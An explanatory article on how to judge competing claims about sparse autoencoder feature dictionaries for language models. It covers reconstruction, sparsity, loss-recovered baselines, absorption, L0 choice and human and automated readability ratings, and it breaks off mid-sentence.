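# How to Judge Competing Claims About the Quality of Learned Feature Dictionaries

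## What a feature dictionary is and why rival claims are hard to settle

A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers extract from the internal activity of a neural network, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept the network represents. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the activity of the first. Since 2023, companies and academic groups have built many dictionaries for language models, which they use to study what a model represents as it processes and generates text, to change its behaviour, and to search it for hidden problems. They usually present a new dictionary with scores that favour it over older ones. But nobody can check a dictionary against the concepts a language model actually represents, because nobody has a list of those concepts.

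### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each activation has 2,048 entries. If earlier layers detect that a passage is in French or concerns a court case, later layers can use that information only if the activations encode it.

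Single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of the activity inside a layer, are poor units of meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a layer with n dimensions encodes far more than n concepts, each as a fixed direction, and any one input activates only a few of them. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some must overlap, and reading off one concept picks up traces of others. The scheme still works because so few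 concepts are active at once.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears on one token in a hundred, both appear together on one token in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear function of h accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is absent.

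Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. As Shi and colleagues point out, two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features do not overlap and no information is lost.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation **x** with n entries and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a larger list of M. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each direction is present, and a decoder, which adds the directions back together:

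$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each of the M units is a latent, and M is the dictionary's width. The vector f holds the latents' firing strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves many latents silent. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary itself, one direction per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b, called biases, to make this loss small:

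$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active latent by adding up the firing strengths and multiplying the total by a constant λ. Designers usually hold each direction at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the firing strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Training uses no labels, so someone must work out afterwards what meaning, if any, each latent has.

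To illustrate the steps, consider a toy dictionary with four latents, a decoder bias of zero and λ = 0.4, applied to the activation x = (1, 2, 1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | Bias | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
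| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 fire, so the decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1), which gives the reconstruction (1.2, 1.6, 0.8). If latent 1 fired on French text and latent 2 on questions, a researcher would read this activation as "French, and a question". Latent 3 overlaps with latent 1 and responds to x as strongly as latent 2 does, and only its larger negative bias keeps it from firing.

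The squared error is 0.24 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12, for a loss of 1.36. Firing strengths of 2.2 and 1.0 would reconstruct the activation better, with a squared error of 0.16, but the penalty would rise to 1.28 and the loss to 1.44. Training therefore produces strengths that are too low. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage" and have developed several later designs to remove it.

Later comparisons involve seven designs, which differ mainly in how they select the latents that fire:

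- ReLU is the original design described above.
- Gated SAEs select the active latents in one calculation and set their strengths in another, with the penalty on the selection only.
- TopK keeps the k largest responses on each token and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. With k = 1, only latent 1 would survive in the example.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one.
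- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves responses above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general concepts to settle in the smallest portion.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before it looks for the next.

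Matching Pursuit differs somewhat because its encoder works in repeated steps. The choice of a plain one-pass encoder is partly a matter of principle. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the network itself may be unable to use a representation that can only be extracted iteratively. According to Shi and colleagues, that argument was left untested.

### Who makes dictionaries, and what they claim

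Two of the largest dictionaries were trained on models that outsiders cannot inspect. In 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million still fired. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents, those that no longer fire, to 7%. OpenAI also released a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an old open model.

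Google DeepMind has published the most. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Producing them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Even so, the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like SAEs.

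Other makers include Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that has released dictionaries for Meta's Llama models, and a group at Fudan University, which built Llama Scope. Alibaba has two suites. Its model developers, the Qwen Team, present one in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). He, Wang and colleagues present the other in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and promised to publish their weights within months of the paper. For *SAEBench* (2025), the independent researchers Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of their own to compare designs under one protocol.

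| Suite | Language models | Width | Design | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | TopK | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly base versions | 32K to 128K | TopK | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned versions | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU | Public |

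Each of these suites covers a different model, so their published scores are not directly comparable. The makers also prepare activations differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which re-measures 44 released dictionaries, lists some of the differences. The Gemma and Llama suites leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length. The Qwen Team discards activations with extremely large values but does not state the cut-off, so others cannot reproduce its conditions exactly.

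Claims of superiority therefore tend to come from a single paper, in which a group trains its new design alongside an older one. The standard evidence is a curve that plots reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, the number of latents active at once. A design whose curve is better at every level of sparsity is called a "Pareto improvement". Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this claim for Gated SAEs, reporting that in typical settings the new design needed half as many active latents for comparable accuracy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the older design 50% more latents because it takes less compute to train. They also had people rate the latents without knowing which design each came from, and could not establish that either was easier to interpret.

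Gao and colleagues then reported that TopK beat ReLU and roughly equalled Gated. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because they judged it slightly better than the alternatives. These results can't simply be combined into one ranking, because the papers did not all compare methods in the same way. Shi and colleagues found that the Gated and TopK comparisons differed in how they matched widths, measured accuracy and dealt with dead latents.

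A deeper problem with the curve is that its two quantities cannot define quality by themselves. In the toy example, adding a fifth latent that points exactly along (1, 2, 1) lets the dictionary reproduce that activation perfectly with one active latent. A dictionary with such a latent for every possible activation would get a perfect score at the greatest possible sparsity, but it would merely have memorised its inputs. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both make this point about an infinitely wide SAE, a limiting case that no real dictionary reaches.

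### Four meanings of quality

Researchers would like to measure whether the latents match the model's own features. Karvonen and colleagues say that researchers rely on sparsity and accuracy instead because there are no labels for those features. Lieberum and colleagues, releasing their 400 SAEs, wrote that there was "no consensus" on a reliable measure of quality. They used "latent" for what an SAE learns and "feature" for what the model is supposed to contain, and warned that many of their 30 million latents probably overlap. The makers of a dictionary choose its width, so the width is not a count of anything found in the model.

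Features also may not all correspond to single directions, as an SAE assumes. Shi and colleagues describe work in which a model's representations of days and months lie on circles, which no single direction can capture, although this interpretation is disputed. An SAE trained on such a model will still produce latents and a reconstruction, and nothing in its output will show that the assumption failed.

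Because research groups cannot measure quality directly, they report other measures under that name. One is fidelity, which means either how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation or how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces that activation. Fidelity is the easiest to measure because the original is always available for comparison.

A latent is readable if someone using the dictionary can describe in words when it fires and the description holds up on new text. For example, Shu and colleagues mention a Claude 3 Sonnet latent for "sycophantic praise", which responds strongly to phrases such as "a generous and gracious man". But Shi and colleagues caution that a model may not use a feature even if the feature is easy to describe.

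A feature dictionary recovers real features if the directions it lists are the ones the network itself uses, as the name implies. Shi and colleagues separate several claims about recovery that are easy to confuse. Researchers can read a feature's value from an activation without having found its direction, and they can find the direction without knowing whether the network uses it. Researchers can check recovery directly when they have generated the data themselves, and partly when a model has learned something with a known state, such as a board game. For an ordinary language model, the evidence is indirect.

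A dictionary's usefulness depends on the job. The Qwen Team argues for its suite mainly by showing that it is useful. In one example, a model answered an English prompt with stray Chinese text. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese and suppressed it, and the stray text disappeared. A safety audit is more demanding, because investigators search a model for dangerous or concealed behaviour without knowing in advance what they will find. A dictionary might help them even if its latents are not the model's true features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be worth having even if the superposition hypothesis were false. But a dictionary could also recover thousands of real features and lack the one the investigators need. Investigators also have other methods, some of which need far fewer resources, so outperforming other dictionaries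 is not enough to make a dictionary useful for an audit.

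## Scores taken from the training objective: reconstruction and sparsity

Training an SAE already involves measuring how well it reconstructs activations and limiting how many latents fire. Every group that trains a dictionary can therefore report fidelity and sparsity with almost no extra work, and most published comparisons between designs rely on these scores. The scores can be calculated in several ways, some of which make the same dictionary look much better than others do.

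### Reconstruction error, explained variance and L0

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. In the toy example with four latents, the squared error on the single activation was 0.24. The MSE grows with the size of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the average activation x̄. Gao and colleagues report this ratio as a normalised MSE. Subtracting it from one gives the explained variance, where E stands for the average over tokens:

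$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that people use the name "explained variance" for two different calculations. The formula above pools all tokens before dividing. SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, instead calculated the ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios. The results can be far apart. For example, suppose one of 100 activations is at a squared distance of 10,000 from the average and the other 99 are at a squared distance of 1. If a dictionary reproduces the large activation perfectly and outputs the average for all the others, its explained variance is 99% (10,000/10,099) when pooled and 1% when calculated token by token.

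Real dictionaries are less lopsided than this. On the SAEs that Heimersheim checked, for the small open model Pythia-70M, the two versions were roughly proportional, though the proportion differed between layers, so comparisons are fairly safe if everyone uses the same version. Heimersheim at first mixed the two, which made a simple clustering method with one active latent per token seem to explain as much variance as SAEs with more than 100. Another researcher, Josh Engels, then pointed out the difference.

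L0 is the average number of latents with a firing strength above zero. In the toy example it was two. Researchers report it alongside fidelity because fidelity alone is easy to achieve. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique published at Stanford, explains that an SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has entries, so without pressure towards sparsity it could learn to copy its input. The copy would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone interpret the model.

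### Loss recovered and its zero point

A small error can matter a lot if later layers depend on the part of the activation that the reconstruction gets wrong. Researchers therefore also run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure its loss. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest score is the increase over the intact model:

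$$\Delta L = L_{SAE} - L_{intact}$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues and many others convert this increase into "loss recovered", by comparing it with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{intact}}{L_{ablated} - L_{intact}}$$

In their version, ablation means setting the whole activation to zero. A dictionary that always outputs zeros would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%.

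If a model's loss is 2.0 when intact, 2.5 when reconstructions replace its activations, and 12.0 when zeros replace them, the dictionary has recovered 95% of the loss. With a milder ablation that raises the loss only to 7.0, the same dictionary recovers 90%. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), uses no ablation and divides the increase in loss by the intact loss. It warns readers not to compare the result with the usual score.

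| What the increase of 0.5 is divided by | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from zero ablation | 1 − 0.5/10.0 | 95% |
| Damage from a milder ablation | 1 − 0.5/5.0 | 90% |
| Loss of the intact model | 1 − 0.5/2.0 | 75% |

Zero ablation makes dictionaries of the residual stream look especially good. The residual stream is the running total that carries the outputs of a model's earlier layers to its later ones, and setting it to zero damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A common alternative is mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes using mean ablation to scale the loss increase, though anyone who does this also needs to report which text the average comes from.

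Arthur Conmy, a lead author on the Gated SAE work, agreed that zero ablation was not a great baseline but said the team kept it mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier papers. The choice did not affect that paper's conclusion, because when two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations of the same model, changing the ablation rescales both scores without changing their order. But it can mislead readers who take a score of 95% to mean that the dictionary has captured nearly everything.

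### Restating the loss as training compute

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, and Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper, argued for a scale based on training compute. A language model's loss falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train a smaller model with the same loss as the large model with reconstructions inserted. In the example above, suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.5 in this range. A loss of 2.5 then corresponds to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, even though the loss recovered is 95%.

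Gao and colleagues reported that their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's loss relative to zero ablation. But GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In an online exchange, Gao guessed that GPT-2, a much weaker model, would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on the zero-ablation scale.

Bushnaq mainly argued that equal steps in loss are not equally important. Reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more compute than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so a linear scale understates the damage to a good model. For example, one set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small kept the loss below 3.6, against 3.3 for the intact model. An increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Bushnaq guessed that most dictionaries of the time, used at a single layer, preserved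 between 1% and 10% of the original compute. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several dictionaries, and their errors may add up.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Gated paper, agreed that the effect was real and easy to overlook, but thought the conversion was hard to do because it needs the right scaling curve for each model. Nanda usually reported the unconverted increase in loss instead. Conmy added that the calculation requires information about smaller models, which can't be obtained from the SAE alone. Gao replied that smaller models take comparatively little compute and that many model families already include them. This is a good answer for a company with its own family of models, but less so for an outsider who has downloaded a single model.

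Nanda also argued that a dictionary might be a useful tool even if it greatly reduces the model's effective compute, and wanted researchers to pay more attention to practical tasks. Gao, too, thought reconstruction was only one axis of quality and proposed explainability as the other. Neither view justifies treating loss recovered as an absolute measure. Publishing the intact, reconstructed and ablated losses would let readers calculate whichever scale they prefer, and Conmy said the revised Gated paper would do so.

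### The curve of fidelity against sparsity

Researchers can't tell which of two designs is better from a single pair of scores, because a designer can always raise fidelity by letting more latents fire. They therefore train each design several times at different levels of sparsity, measure fidelity by MSE or loss recovered, and compare the resulting curves. With ReLU SAEs they vary the penalty λ, and with TopK they set the number of active latents directly. They can't compare final training losses instead, because, as Anthropic's researchers noted on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, losses with different values of λ are not comparable. Those researchers wrote that they ultimately chose the values that gave the most useful latents.

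A better curve may not reflect better directions, though. Gao and colleagues tested this by recalculating the firing strengths in trained SAEs to minimise the error, while keeping the directions and the choice of active latents fixed. The strengths in ReLU SAEs tended to rise, because the penalty had shrunk them, and the recalculation closed part of the gap to TopK. That part of the gap therefore came from how accurately each design set the strengths, not from the directions it had learned. Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU SAE with a mild penalty and dropping its weaker latents afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a strong penalty. So the position of a curve depends partly on how the evaluator reaches each level of sparsity.

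The choice of fidelity measure also affects comparisons. At the same MSE, TopK dictionaries gave a lower language-model loss than the other designs Gao and colleagues tested. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a brief final stage of training, aimed partly at preserving the model's predictions, substantially reduces the increase in loss caused by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. A dictionary trained with this stage will look better on loss than one trained on reconstruction error alone.

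Comparisons between groups are harder still, because at least eight conditions affect the figures:

| Condition | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|
| Model | At fixed sparsity, Gao and colleagues needed wider dictionaries to reach the same MSE on larger models. |
| Layer | In Pythia-70M, Heimersheim's clustering method with 4,096 clusters explained 86% of the variance at layer 3 and 72% at layer 4. |
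| Text | The intact model's loss differs between, say, computer code and news, and a dictionary may do worse on text unlike its training data. |
| Context length | Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and suspected that these were too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Heimersheim used 128. |
| First tokens | The first token of a passage can have an enormous activation, which may dominate the pooled explained variance. |
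| Normalisation | Rescaling activations to the same length stops the largest ones from dominating the error. |
| Width | A wider dictionary can reach a lower error with the same number of active latents. |
| Training budget | OpenAI trained its largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, while academic comparisons often use 500 million to 1 billion. |

Gao and colleagues say that comparing MSE across widths is unfair. Bussmann and Leask help explain why in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They sorted the latents of larger SAEs into those that carry information missing from a smaller SAE and those that only use fewer active latents to express information the smaller one already had. The second kind improves the reconstruction-sparsity curve without adding information about the model.

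Dead latents can also make the stated width misleading. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs on artificial data whose underlying directions overlapped heavily. At typical levels of sparsity, over 95% of the latents were dead.

A training budget in tokens is also ambiguous, because some groups store a batch of activations and train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* found that repeating a stored batch worked about as well as collecting new activations, as long as the batch was varied enough.

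### Clusters and rare concepts

Even under identical conditions, a dictionary with a better reconstruction-sparsity curve can be the worse one. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary gets a perfect score by memorising its inputs.

Heimersheim's clustering experiment is a modest version of this case on real data. K-means sorts activations into groups and represents each activation by the centre of its group, so exactly one "latent" is active per token. With 4,096 or 16,384 groups, it explained 72–87% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations, which was comparable to ordinary ReLU SAEs, although better SAEs often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim did not count the result for or against SAEs, and cautioned that it came from a weekend experiment and that the SAEs might have been weak. But the result undermines the common inference that activations are sums of separate concepts if a few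 active latents explain most of their variance, because K-means can score nearly as high without adding anything together.

Fidelity scores are also averages over tokens, so they give rare concepts very little weight. In a simplified account, a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears without a latent of its own, and a smaller amount c when it has one. Adding a latent for a feature that appears with probability p then lowers the average loss by p(1 − c). A latent for a feature on one token in ten therefore lowers the loss a million times as much as a latent for a feature on one token in ten million. Leaving out latents for a thousand of the rarer features would raise the average loss by at most 0.0001. That increase would be too small to see on the curve, but the omission would matter a great deal to investigators looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

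### Absorption

The sparsity objective rewards absorption, a fault that David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Absorption arises when one concept is a special case of another.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the particular word "snake" along a perpendicular direction w, both of length one. The activation for "snake" is then s + w, and the activations for other words beginning with S also contain s. A dictionary with one latent for each direction would use both latents on "snake". Training can reduce this to one by turning the "snake" latent towards s + w, so that it supplies both parts. The "starts with S" latent is then unnecessary on this word, and the encoder can keep it off by taking the dot product of the activation with s − w instead of s. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake" and still 1 on other words beginning with S.

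| On the word "snake" | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of firing strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Does the "starts with S" latent fire? | Yes | No |

The dictionary is sparser and reconstructs equally well, so its reconstruction-sparsity curve improves, but its latents are less trustworthy. Someone who examines the "starts with S" latent will find that it fires on most of the right words and may reasonably give it that label. The label will fail on "snake" and on any other word whose own latent has absorbed the letter, and examining the "starts with S" latent alone won't reveal these exceptions. If the general concept were "false statement", an investigator could miss falsehoods about any subject that had its own latent.

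A score that rewards sparsity cannot detect feature absorption, so Karvonen and colleagues measure it separately in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs do well on that measure despite a slightly worse curve of reconstruction against sparsity.

### When too few latents are active

Absorption occurs only when one concept is a special case of another. But *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an ordinary correlation between concepts is enough to spoil a dictionary if L0 is too low.

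For example, suppose feature B is present 80% of the time when feature A is, each has strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent points along A alone, it leaves out B whenever B is present, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it instead contributes A plus 0.8 of B, the error is small when B is present and larger when B is absent, but the average falls to 0.16. The mixed latent scores better even though it doesn't represent either concept on its own.

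Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with known features. Their smallest experiment had five features, one of which was correlated with the other four, and two features were active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and four latents took on a component of the feature correlated with the others. When the correlation was negative, the latents took on a negative component. Their example for a language model is a latent for French poetry that might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

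They then used 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Because they knew the true features, they could also build the correct dictionary by hand and limit it to five active latents. Its MSE was 4.88, while the SAE with the wrong directions achieved 2.73. Anyone choosing between the two by their curves would discard the correct dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so some small changes make it less accurate but reduce the error.

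SAEs that began training with too few active latents never fully recovered, whereas those that began with too many recovered once L0 was lowered to the correct value.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for real language models, so the authors looked for a measurable sign that L0 is wrong. Mixed latents share components, so they should point in more similar directions. The authors measured this as the average similarity between all pairs of latents. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on a benchmark of more than 100 labelled detection tasks peaked at about the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the authors conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

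The experiments on artificial data show that relying on the curve can lead researchers to reject a correct dictionary. The figure of 200 is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the similarity measure sometimes has a long, flat minimum, which makes it better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. They also suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Their artificial data contained a fixed set of perpendicular features, which a language model may not have.

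Researchers disagree about whether sparsity has a correct value. Chaudhry and colleagues call it a design choice that balances readability against reconstruction. In one of their tests, an older method settled near the true number of active features whatever its settings, and they counted this as a lack of flexibility. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw JumpReLU SAEs do much the same and praised the training method for it. If the features belong to the model, the number active on a given token is a fact about the model, so a designer cannot freely choose it. Designers have more choice if they only want a convenient summary of the activations.

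### Other measures that Gao and colleagues tried

Because they did not regard a better curve as the goal, Gao and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries in four further ways:

- Downstream loss is the language model's loss with reconstructions inserted, as described above.
- Probe loss tests for expected concepts. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a language, the researchers found the single latent that best predicted the answer and recorded its remaining error.
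- Explainability tests whether a simple pattern of tokens predicts when a latent fires. A good pattern must cover most of the latent's activity and must not match text on which the latent is silent.
- Ablation sparsity shows how narrowly a latent affects the output. The researchers switched off one latent and measured how many of the model's next-token scores changed over a short stretch of text. The effect was equivalent to changing 10–14% of the scores, against 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

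Wider dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Raising the number of active latents (L0) improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. These trends did not hold when L0 approached the number of entries in the activation. The best L0 for detecting a known concept may therefore be too high for someone who wants latents with simple descriptions, and the curve of fidelity against sparsity doesn't show which L0 suits either purpose.

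These measures also have weaknesses. Gao and colleagues describe the probe measure as quite noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have. Their token patterns could capture only very simple latents.

### The case for keeping fidelity scores

Unlike the alternatives, fidelity requires no labels, human raters or second language model as a judge. Every token provides a measurement, so repeating the measurement on a large sample gives nearly the same average. Gao and colleagues fitted smooth formulas that predicted MSE from width and sparsity. That regularity makes fidelity useful for tuning a design and noticing when training has gone wrong.

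A dictionary also needs some fidelity, because if its reconstruction leaves out information that the model uses, an explanation built from the active latents will leave it out too. The GPT-4 dictionary's reconstruction, for example, lacked whatever separates GPT-4 from a model with a tenth of its training compute. When two dictionaries have the same width, L0 and training data and describe the same layer of the same model, a large gap in fidelity is a good reason to doubt the less faithful one. Even then, it is safer to compare them at several values of L0, including values in the hundreds, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that mixing concepts brings less advantage.

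How much fidelity is enough depends on how the dictionary will be used. Someone who claims to have explained a model's whole computation has to account for reconstruction error that someone using a single latent to detect French text could mostly ignore. Perfect fidelity may not be desirable. Gao and colleagues found that their formulas fitted much better when they included a constant error that no increase in width would remove. They suggested that some of this error might be noise in the activations, which a dictionary of concepts need not reproduce.

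## Ratings of readability by people and by language models

Researchers test whether a latent is readable by showing a person or a language model some of the text on which it fires and asking what the passages have in common. Human judgement is more direct evidence, but people are slow, and the published studies are too small to distinguish between designs of similar quality.

### Studies with human raters

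In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They wanted a latent's description to fit both the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. Their rating rubric ran from 0 to 14. Nick Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues judged the typical latent to be interpretable. They compared latents with neurons, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between two dictionary designs.

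Google DeepMind ran two studies that compared designs. In the blind ratings for the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters the latents in random order and hid which design and layer each came from, although a software problem revealed which latents came from Gemma's attention layers. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the paper on JumpReLU SAEs, used much the same procedure with three designs. Raters in both studies answered "yes", "maybe" or "no".

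| | Gated study | JumpReLU study |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | ReLU, Gated | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU |
| Language models | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Raters | 5 for Pythia, 7 for Gemma | 5 |
| Latents rated | 150 for Pythia, 192 for Gemma | 405, five from each of 81 SAEs |
| Question | Does some explanation fit, especially on the strongest examples? | Does the latent mostly have one meaning? |
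| Result | No significant difference | Similar ratings |

In the Gated study, each rater judged latents of both designs from the same part of the same model, which gave 171 matched pairs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. The average would differ by that much if the Gated latent scored one point higher in about one pair in eight and the same in the rest. The result favours Gated latents, but chance could explain it.

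The JumpReLU study had 135 ratings per design. If about half the latents in each design were rated "yes", two designs would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take around 1,600 ratings per design. "Similarly interpretable" therefore means that no large difference exists, and five ratings per SAE are far too few to rank individual dictionaries. The raters also only had to find an explanation that seemed to fit, not use it to predict when the latent would fire on new text.

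### How a language model scores a description

Automated scoring adds that prediction step. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to describe neurons, and others soon applied it to SAEs. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model over a large collection of text and record where the latent fires and how strongly.
2. Show some of the firing passages to a second model, the explainer, and ask for a short description. The team behind *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, showed it ten passages that activated the latent and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long.
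3. Give the description to a scorer, which may be the same model or another one, and ask it to predict the latent's firing on passages that the explainer has not seen.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded firing.

Bills and colleagues used a form of step 3 called simulation. The scorer estimates the firing strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates â and the true strengths a:

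$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the latent scores about 0. Estimating the latent's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five methods that need less. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A third method, intervention scoring, tests whether the effects of changing a latent make sense, and it explained some latents that the other methods could not.

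Automation makes much larger samples possible. The JumpReLU team ran simulation on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and found a slightly higher average correlation for JumpReLU than for Gated, but correlations varied far more among latents of the same design. The team skipped part of step 3 by having the scorer predict strengths on the same passages the explainer had used, although the scorer didn't see the true strengths. The human and automated results both suggest that the designs are close on average, but they don't show how often a person and a language model would agree about the same latent.

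### A worked detection score

*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a language model built to have few active neurons, uses a compact version of detection. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then classified 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. The average accuracy was 0.866.

Suppose a latent has the description "French text", and the scorer answers "yes" to nine of the ten firing passages and to two of the ten silent ones. Its accuracy is

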